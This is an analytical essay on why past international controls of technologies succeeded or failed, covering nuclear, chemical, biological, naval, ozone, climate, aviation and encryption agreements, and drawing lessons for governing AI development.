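Governments have sometimes tried to control similar weapons technologies in different ways. Comparing these attempts can help explain why one agreement holds and another collapses, which averages over dozens of treaties don't. In 1946 governments considered putting nearly all nuclear technology under a world authority, and in 1968 they settled for a much narrower treaty. They also banned biological and chemical weapons, but only the chemical ban has inspectors.

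### Nuclear technology: a world authority or a narrower bargain?

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its government proposed handing the dangerous part of the technology to an international body. The idea came from a State Department report whose consultants, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspections alone would never be enough. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the proposed Atomic Development Authority would have owned the world's uranium mines and refineries and run every activity that could lead to a bomb, while states kept power stations and other peaceful uses under licence. It would also have spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the system collapsed.

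Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, made it tougher. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. His version also began with a survey of Soviet resources and had the United States give up its bombs last, so the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then backed out with its arsenal intact.

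Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then work out how to check compliance. Each country would set its own penalties. Each side's plan required the other to take the early risk.

At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

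Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" because several obstacles each stood in the way of a deal. Stalin wanted a bomb and would not admit foreign inspectors. Many American officials believed the bomb protected Europe from a larger Soviet army, and they expected to keep their monopoly for years. Soviet leaders would have seen any monitoring that satisfied the United States as a threat to their state's survival, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have helped, though they warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side and that this is a single case.

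Only two governments effectively had to agree to the Baruch Plan, and atomic energy in 1946 was a small industry with almost no customers, so neither the number of countries nor the range of uses explains why the plan failed. A cap on AI would face a similar rivalry, and many industries already depend on AI. Optimists can reply that a radical plan became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, so a shock can greatly change what governments will propose. But Baruch's team would accept only a deal that required the United States to give up little. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly treat the plan as a warning, although some have revived the idea of international control for AI.

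The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less. It left nuclear energy under national control and let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons, in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. The other parties promised not to acquire any. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree because both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb and neither had to give up a weapon.

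In return, other members get help using nuclear energy from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that they don't divert material to weapons. The agency can't punish states itself, but it can report them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The superpowers also applied pressure directly. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop their weapons programmes. American protection also gave Japan and many European countries less reason to build a bomb.

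In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries could have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964. Nine have nuclear weapons today. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, only three of them acquired the weapons after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. South Africa dismantled its arsenal, and three former Soviet republics gave up the weapons they had inherited.

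This comparison overstates the treaty's effect. Only five countries had tested a bomb by the end of 1964, so Kennedy's forecast was wrong before the treaty existed, perhaps because bombs were expensive and alliances already offered protection. Fuhrmann and Lupu's statistical comparison of members with similar non-members is better evidence that the treaty itself made a difference.

Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea all ran secret nuclear projects while they were members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspections alone stopped none of them. Iraq lost its programme after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Libya abandoned its own in 2004, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

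In Iran's case, an opposition group revealed the secret nuclear work in 2002, before inspectors had found it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. The IAEA found that Iran had violated its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA's reports showed that Iran was complying. Iran then began to break the limits. Governments negotiating over AI will know that a state can comply with an agreement and still lose the benefits it was promised.

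Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The bombing badly damaged Iran's programme, but inspectors now know less about what remains. By November 2026 Iran had still not let them return to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026) or enter an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iranian members of parliament are debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

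The treaty still has 191 parties. But in May 2026 their five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row, partly because of a dispute over Iran, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

### Does a ban need inspectors?

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Each bans an entire category of weapon, and nearly every country has joined both.

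Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise not to develop, make or stockpile germ weapons, but no inspectors check that they comply. Since 1987 members have been expected to report each year on their own laboratories and on outbreaks of disease, and a support office with a staff of three handles the paperwork. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

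The Soviet Union started Biopreparat, a secret germ weapons programme, in 1973, the year after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues report that Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for use on intercontinental missiles. Western intelligence agencies learned its true scale only from defectors, and the first, Vladimir Pasechnik, didn't reach Britain until 1989, about 16 years after the programme began. Whistleblowers could also take years to expose a secret AI project, although such a project may be harder to hide in a society less closed than the Soviet Union.

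The chemical convention created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit chemical plants and watch members destroy their stocks. By July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stockpile, the inspectors had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

Some of this destruction would have happened without the convention. In 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature, the US Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons. The convention more clearly helped by letting other countries confirm that the weapons were gone.

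Inspectors can only oversee the destruction of weapons that a state admits to having. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended some of its rights in 2021, but Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at 12 hours' notice, and the other member cannot refuse. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because if inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and might face an inspection in return.

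The chemical weapons convention has a better record than the biological one, but inspections are only part of the reason. It took effect after the Cold War, when the countries with the largest stockpiles were already willing to give them up. Chemical weapons are also easier to monitor, because an army needs tonnes of them, whereas a country can grow a biological arsenal from a small culture of bacteria in equipment that also makes vaccines.

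Governments tried to add inspections to the biological convention. Experts began to study possible methods in 1991, and negotiations on a protocol followed, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Wasil and colleagues report two American objections: the checks wouldn't catch cheats, and inspectors might expose American companies' trade secrets. On the first, Ambassador Donald Mahley complained that a state could still hide major work in "legitimately undeclared facilities", meaning sites that the rules did not require it to report. Giving inspectors wider access would have answered that objection but made the second worse. The negotiators needed consensus, so the talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

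### How long do limits last?

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, mainly to avoid an expensive arms race. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons each and set the total size of the American, British and Japanese battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. It had no inspectors, and the only penalty for cheating was that rivals would build more ships too.

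The powers scrapped ships and built few new battleships for more than a decade. But they competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, until the three largest navies capped those as well in 1930. Japan came to resent its smaller share. It gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

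The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments promised to respect the limits anyway, but each found it harder to confirm that the other was doing so. The treaty expired in February 2026. It was the last remaining arms control agreement between the two countries, according to *Three Strikes* (2026), an article by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

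| Agreement between rivals | Limits in force | How they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan withdrew |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew to build missile defences |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired, three years after Russia suspended its part |

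These limits lasted between 13 and 31 years. That would be long enough for the ten-year delay in *AI 2040*, but the sample is favourable because it leaves out SALT II and START II, two other nuclear arms treaties that never entered into force. The limits also covered weapons that take years to build, which gave each country time to respond if another left. The battleship *Yamato* took about four years to build, while a large AI training run takes a few months.

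Outright bans have tended to stay formally in force longer. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, yet *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) finds that it has worked remarkably well. Armies gave up little, since they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. But the ban probably had some effect, because a Chinese company was marketing a blinding laser in the year governments agreed on it. A ban can also stay in force while a government violates it, as the biological convention did for most of the existence of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program.

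### Which features predict success?

Scharre and Lamberth, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argue that whether a limit on a weapon succeeds depends on how desirable and how feasible the limit is. The most important factor is the weapon's military value. A limit is more desirable when that value is low, when the weapon seems horrible, and when each state fears that its enemies will use it too. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it and see whether others do, and how many states must agree.

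A rough application of these criteria to the main cases gives mixed results.

| Case | Military value | Clear rule? | Could others check? | States needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Very high | Yes | Only with very wide access | 2 | Never adopted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Very high | Yes | Mostly | Many | Mostly held |
| Chemical convention | Moderate | Yes | Mostly | Many | Mostly held |
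| Biological convention | Disputed | Yes | No | Many | Broken on a huge scale |
| Washington Naval Treaty | High | Yes | Yes | 5 | Held for 13 years |
| New START | Very high | Complicated | Yes, until inspections stopped | 2 | Mostly held for 15 years |
| Blinding laser ban | Low | Yes | Not fully | Many | Has held |

The laser ban, the Baruch Plan, and the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons all fit well. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons, but states that have them value them too much to give them up.

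The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits Scharre and Lamberth's criteria badly, because many states agreed to forgo the most powerful weapon ever made. Most of them had never possessed it, and alliances, civilian benefits and the threat of sanctions made the promise easier to keep. Scharre and Lamberth mention such threats and inducements but don't include them among their main criteria. Barrett's work on penalties suggests that threats and inducements belong there.

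The biological convention is also awkward for them. They count the ban on biological weapons among the more successful ones, partly because it is simple and complete, but that didn't stop the Soviet Union from violating it. The case also shows how hard it is to judge military value in advance. The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969, while Soviet leaders thought such weapons worth an enormous secret programme. Once states have abandoned a weapon, people can easily conclude that it was never very useful.

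The naval treaty and New START show that states will sometimes limit weapons they value highly. Both let each country keep a large force and limited only how much it could add. A cap that let the United States and China keep their existing AI systems would be more like these treaties than like a ban. Such a cap would still be harder to accept if either country expected the next generation of AI to decide their rivalry.

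Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also find that complete bans survive war better than rules that allow a weapon against some targets but not others. They recount that Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed. They also cite the political scientist James Morrow, whose study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. On this evidence, a rule that kept AI out of nuclear command entirely is more likely to hold than one that let AI choose military targets but not civilian ones.

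Scharre and Lamberth argue that states need some way to see what others are doing, but need formal inspections mainly for weapons that others could develop in secret. This fits the cases better than the conclusion of Wasil and colleagues, who studied the IAEA, the START treaties, the chemical and biological conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods. They conclude that verification is essential, which is too strong as a general rule because the naval treaty and the laser ban had no formal verification. Both views imply that a cap on AI would need inspectors, since states could train AI in secret.

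Another of their lessons is that agreements attract members by sharing benefits, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. But sharing a dual-use technology can spread the weapon. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made its first nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The leading AI powers might avoid this by letting other countries use AI systems over the internet without handing over the models. They could then withdraw access from a country that broke the rules.

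The clearest arms control rules are hard to copy for AI. The economist Thomas Schelling explained that both sides in a war could recognise a rule of "no gas", while "some gas" raised questions about how much and where. A rule of "no AI" would be less clear, and Scharre and Lamberth compare it to what a promise to fight without industrialisation would have been in the late nineteenth century. States did restrict particular industrial products, including poison gas. A limit on training compute would also be precise, but governments would have to keep lowering it.

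How members make decisions would therefore matter a great deal. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has blocked updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, since updates require consensus, and that other members have had to impose new controls outside the arrangement. The OPCW could suspend Syria's rights because it doesn't need every member's consent. If an AI treaty required consensus to lower its limit, any member that wanted more powerful AI could block the change.

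## What happened when governments tried to control technologies in everyday commercial use?

When a treaty limits battleships or warheads, few people outside governments, armies and arms makers lose anything. A limit on a commercial technology such as AI also affects the firms that sell it and the people who use it every day. Governments have largely succeeded in controlling ozone-destroying chemicals and civil aircraft, but they fell far short with fossil fuels and gave up most of their controls on encryption software.

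### Why did the ozone treaty work?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators, propelled hair spray and filled the bubbles in plastic foam. When they escape, they drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that shields life from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required developed countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1998. In 1990 the members agreed to end production and use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to the end of 1995. Developing countries got more time, as SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures* sets out.

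| Chemicals | Typical use | Developed countries stop by | Developing countries stop by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Refrigerators, aerosols, foams | End of 1995 | 2010 |
| Halons | Fire extinguishers | End of 1993 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | Cleaning metal parts | End of 1995 | 2015 |
| HCFCs, the first replacements for CFCs | Air conditioners | 2020 | 2040, later moved to 2030 |

The protocol now has 198 parties and covers nearly 100 chemicals. According to the United Nations Environment Programme, it has phased out 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the old chemicals stay in the air for decades. Unusual weather made the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole the seventh largest in 48 years. But NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, reports that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had still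 been what they were in 2000.

Most countries met most of their targets well ahead of schedule, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012). By Downs and colleagues' test, early compliance could mean that the targets required little, but the members kept tightening them. They also gave reluctant countries two new reasons to take part.

One reason was the ban on trade with outsiders. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the ban was meant to stop producers from moving their factories to countries that had not signed. The threat was credible because the ban cost members little and protected their own chemical companies from cheaper competitors. The other reason was a fund, set up in 1991, that has approved more than $3 billion in help for developing countries, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after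 the members had agreed on the fund. Both countries had hundreds of millions of people who did not yet own a refrigerator, so their production of CFCs could have grown enormously.

The chemical companies had fought the first proposals. DuPont, the American firm that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, studied replacements in the 1970s but shelved most of the work, because they would cost more and few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. By 1986 DuPont expected American restrictions whatever other countries did. It preferred rules that also bound its foreign competitors, so it publicly supported an international limit. In March 1988, within two weeks of a scientific panel's report linking CFCs to ozone loss, it announced it would stop making them. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the replacements at higher prices.

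Regulation was therefore partly responsible for the substitutes. A firm limit on dangerous AI systems might likewise push developers to build safer ones that do the same work, but the case for expecting this is weaker. Chemists in 1986 already knew which compounds were likely to replace CFCs, whereas nobody yet knows how to build very powerful AI that is reliably safe.

Governments also had little to lose. An American government analysis in 1988 put the cost of the protocol to the United States at about $21 billion. It put the benefit, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. Even if the benefit estimate was fifty times too high, the United States would still have gained by acting alone, which no state does in Barrett's model.

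### How did the ozone rules keep up with the industry?

The ozone treaty is easier to update than the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose consensus rule let Russia block changes. According to EPA, members can speed up the cuts in any chemical already on the list, and the change automatically applies to every country that has ratified the treaty. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. With a similar rule, members of an AI treaty could lower a compute limit over one member's objection, though the United States and China might refuse to join on those terms.

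Members have also had to add new chemicals to the list. Companies first replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then with HFCs, which don't damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added 18 HFCs. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Hanson predicts that AI rules would expand in a similar way. The ozone rules stayed manageable as they grew because the chemicals came from one industry and had a limited number of uses.

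The treaty works without international inspectors. Countries report their own production, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. The measurements revealed cheating without revealing anything else about Chinese industry, so they avoided the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. An AI training run emits nothing as easy to identify from abroad.

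Even this treaty has gaps. It still allows factories to use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other products. According to research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), emissions from this use, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

### Why didn't the same design work for fossil fuels?

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required developed countries to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 to 5 percent below the 1990 level. *Lessons for COP30* (Jenish, 2025) rates this target as only moderately demanding. Some of the cut had already happened, because heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc collapsed in the early 1990s. China and India had no binding targets. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that bound only developed countries, and the United States never ratified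 the protocol.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol but missed its emissions target by a wide margin. Under the penalty rule, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 million tonnes had to cut an extra 130 million in the next period. Canada avoided this by leaving in December 2012, two weeks before the first period ended.

The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. Nearly every country joined. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Eos reports that the second departure will cancel about 0.1°C of the expected progress.

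Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the UN's latest report on the gap between climate pledges and goals, puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024. If countries keep all their pledges, emissions will fall 11 to 15 percent from 2025 levels by 2035. Keeping warming below 2°C requires a 24 percent cut, and the path with the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C requires 45 percent. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that warming will reach 2.6°C by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C if they only continue current policies.

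The main difference from ozone was the cost. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and in 1997 nothing could replace most of them at a similar price. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. Later estimates of the damage from warming are much higher, but American politicians at the time had estimates like these. The estimates for CFCs had been almost the reverse, with benefits far above costs.

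Fossil fuel producers also had more to lose than CFC producers. DuPont could sell the chemicals that replaced CFCs, but a coal company has no particular advantage in making solar panels, and some governments depend on oil for most of their income.

A penalty like Montreal's would also have been much harder to use. Montreal's members could refuse to buy CFCs from outsiders without disrupting other trade, but firms use fossil energy to make and move nearly everything, so a similar ban would have cut off most trade with any country outside the treaty. The European Union's narrower measure, a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, took effect in January 2026.

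Jenish sees a trade-off between how many countries join an environmental treaty and how much it demands of them. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement fit this pattern well. But the Montreal Protocol has universal membership and demanding targets, so a treaty can have both if its members can afford to pay reluctant countries and penalise outsiders.

### Did cheap clean energy do what the treaties did not?

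Efforts to limit greenhouse gas emissions have partly succeeded. Electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90 percent less in 2023 than in 2010. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, notes that solar and wind power have consistently grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement. Global emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015, but have grown by only 0.8 percent a year since then. Projected warming under current policies has fallen by about 1°C since 2015, according to Health Policy Watch.

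It's hard to say how much credit the Paris Agreement deserves for this. In 2025 UNEP called the agreement's role "pivotal", according to Carbon Brief, but UNEP has an interest in the success of climate diplomacy. German subsidies and Chinese factories were driving down the price of solar panels well before 2015. The agreement may still have helped by persuading investors that demand for clean energy would last. Even with cheap solar power, the world isn't on course to meet the treaty's goals. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

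Cheaper solar power makes it easier for countries to give up coal, but cheaper AI would weaken an AI treaty, as Hanson argues. Falling prices would help such a treaty only if safe systems became cheaper faster than dangerous ones.

### Is civil aviation a counterexample?

Aircraft have many makers and many uses, both civil and military. Yet nearly every country applies the same basic safety rules to civil flights. The Chicago Convention, signed by 52 states in 1944, set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 members and sets minimum standards for aircraft, crews, airports and air traffic control. Governments must recognise one another's certificates if the rules for issuing them meet those standards.

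A country gains by following these standards even if nobody forces it to. An airline that flies to forty countries needs forty governments to accept its aircraft and pilots, and a pilot approaching a foreign airport needs to understand the controller. A country that ignores the rules loses routes, so it can't free-ride the way a country outside a climate treaty can. The system worked without the Soviet Union, which didn't join ICAO until 1970.

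Countries can also turn away airlines they consider unsafe. Since 1992 the United States has rated how well other governments supervise their airlines. It downgraded India in January 2014, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to American cities. India hired more inspectors and got its rating back in April 2015. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019 and many other countries followed. The United States, which had certified the aircraft, did not ground it until 13 March.

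A passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, radar and training account for much of the improvement, and airlines would have wanted them even without regulation. But shared rules helped these advances spread to countries that could not have tested them alone.

This is real evidence against the view that breadth or a large number of countries makes joint regulation impossible, but much weaker evidence that governments could agree to hold a technology back. The safety rules don't require any country to have fewer or slower aircraft, and the convention exempts military aircraft.

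Governments have done far worse when aviation rules required sacrifice. The states that met in Chicago agreed on safety but not on who could fly which routes and at what price, so they left most of that to deals between pairs of countries. Governments have also struggled to agree on aircraft emissions. In 2012 the European Union tried to charge foreign airlines for the carbon they emitted on flights to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to pay, the US Congress authorised the government to do the same, and the EU suspended the charge for those flights. ICAO agreed on its own scheme in 2016, but participation is voluntary until 2027, and China, India and Russia stayed out of the voluntary stage. The countries, industry and organisation were the same as for safety, but with emissions each country could gain by leaving the cost of cuts to others.

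The internet has a similar history. Its networks are useful because they can connect to one another, so engineers around the world adopted common technical standards without a treaty. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts that the American government asked the engineers' standards body to change its protocols so that officials could lawfully intercept messages. The engineers refused, saying the change would harm security and privacy. Their willingness to cooperate on connecting networks gave governments little power over what the networks did.

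Common tests for AI products could work much as aviation rules do. A developer that wanted to sell in many countries would prefer to pass one set of tests, and governments could refuse access to products that failed. Software would be harder to keep out than aircraft, since anybody can download a published model. Refusing entry also wouldn't protect a country from a dangerous system that its developer never tried to export. Unlike an unsafe aircraft, which can't crash in a country it never enters, an AI system could attack that country's computers from abroad.

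### Why did controls on encryption collapse?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Armies and spies were almost its only users until the 1970s. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, feared that it would soon be unable to read them. Vermeer, a researcher at the think tank RAND, describes how the NSA tried to cut off research funding and warned the organisers of a conference that it would violate arms export rules. Congress responded with hearings. In 1979 the NSA began to discuss the problem openly with universities, which agreed to let the agency review some research within limits.

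The United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export for about two decades. In the mid-1990s, companies could generally export a program only if its keys were no more than 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, about 1.1 trillion, so a computer that tried a million a second would get through them all in less than 13 days. The programs that companies sold at home used 128-bit keys, which have 2<sup>88</sup> times as many possible values, too many for any computer to try.

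In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers. As computers got faster, the encryption that American companies could export became useless for banking and shopping, just as both were moving online. Foreign customers could buy stronger products from firms in countries with looser rules, so American companies lost sales. Vermeer finds some evidence that the harm to the American software industry was significant.

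Encryption code was also easy to move. The export rules exempted printed books, so supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, published its code in book form in 1997. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Programmers argued in American courts that the constitutional right to free speech protected code. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider use of encryption "outweigh the disadvantages". The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000.

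These were mainly US rules, so they are only a partial test of joint regulation. In December 1998 the United States did persuade the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to restrict strong encryption in mass-market software, but it loosened its own rules thirteen months later.

Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption while they lasted, but the determined users who probably worried the NSA most could still get it. The controls also caused lasting damage. Engineers built the option of weak, exportable encryption into common standards, and in 2015 security researchers found that attackers could still force websites to use it. In 2023 researchers found a related weakness in a radio standard that police and emergency services use in many countries.

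Vermeer attributes the collapse largely to a loss of consensus. The NSA had persuaded academics that its concerns were legitimate, but it later shut companies out of its decisions, and their priorities diverged from the agency's. Better consultation might have reduced the resentment, but online businesses would still have needed strong encryption and been able to get it elsewhere, so the growth of commercial use was probably the deeper cause.

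Vermeer finds that governments control physical things much more successfully than information. Frontier AI depends on chips, which gives governments an advantage that the NSA lacked with encryption, at least until a developer publishes a model. Wide access to encryption was also easier to defend than wide access to some AI capabilities would be, because encryption mostly protects the people who use it. A system that helps design pathogens could make everyone less safe if it were widely available.

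### What separated success from failure?

| Technology | Could a country gain by complying alone? | What did users give up? | Could members penalise outsiders? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes, at least the United States | Little, once substitutes arrived | Yes, by refusing trade | 99 percent phased out |
| Fossil fuels | Mostly no | A great deal, until clean energy became cheap | Only at great cost | Emissions near record levels |
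| Civil aviation safety | Yes | Little | Yes, by refusing entry | Common rules almost everywhere |
| Encryption | No, its firms lost sales | Secure communication | No | Most controls gone by 2000 |

The rules that succeeded let people keep what they valued about the technology. People still had refrigerators after the Montreal Protocol, and aviation rules made flying more attractive. The climate treaties and the encryption controls required users to pay more or go without. Successful rules also came with a penalty that members could impose without much harm to themselves. Breadth seems to matter mainly because it makes these two conditions harder to meet. When a technology is used throughout the economy, substitutes are harder to find and penalties disrupt more trade.

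Four cases can't prove this. The favourable conditions occurred together, so we can't tell whether ozone rules would have worked with substitutes but no trade ban, or with a trade ban but no substitutes. A pattern could also easily appear by chance in so few cases. If a researcher considered five irrelevant features, and coin tosses decided whether each case had each feature, there would be about a 28 percent chance that at least one feature would appear in both successes and neither failure. The four cases are also famous, and less famous attempts might show a different pattern.

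Comparisons within a single case are more convincing because fewer other factors change. The governments that agreed on aviation safety could not agree to charge airlines for carbon. Countries that resisted giving up fossil fuels in 1997 began to install solar power quickly once it became cheap. Both comparisons support the view that the cost of complying matters more than the number of countries involved or the breadth of the technology.

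On this evidence, shared safety tests for AI have fairly good prospects, because developers could gain from them and users would give up little. A cap on development looks more like a limit on fossil fuels, with large costs and no ready substitute. The prospects for a cap would improve if the United States or China came to believe that it would benefit from slowing down even if the other did not, as the United States believed about cutting CFCs.

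## How often are valuable technologies held back without a treaty?

A government that thinks a technology will harm its own people can refuse it on its own. If enough governments do this, most of the world goes without the technology even though there is no treaty. Grace thinks this happens often and that people who call slowing AI a radical idea have overlooked it.

She lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value but that people have pursued far more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, new recreational drugs, human cloning, human gene editing and medical research. In one medical case, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, an infection that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s.

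Grace also doubts that economic incentives are as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. About 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses and nobody opposed penicillin, but serious efforts to turn it into a drug didn't begin until 1939.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has compiled a longer catalogue, which he summarises in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Many of his cases are military. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, or "death dust", even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Among the civilian cases, Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries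 because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Maas thinks such cases are more common than the record suggests. When arms control fails, everyone can see the weapons, but abandoned projects get little attention, and governments may never publish the files. People also misread the cases they know about, because they tend to assume that a technology a state dropped would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it could have worked.

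Restraint can also be overcounted. A secret programme can be mistaken for restraint until somebody exposes it, as Biopreparat was for about 16 years. Maas accepts that many projects ended because of cost, infighting or political upheaval, not caution. Nuclear-powered aircraft, another of his examples, had little purpose once long-range missiles worked.

### Cloned and gene-edited babies

After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many people predicted that someone would clone a human no matter what governments did. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, the media scholar Dave Karpf looked through old issues of *Wired* and found writers repeatedly making this case between 1997 and 2002. The magazine's February 2001 cover story predicted that someone would clone a human within twelve months, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has ever done it.

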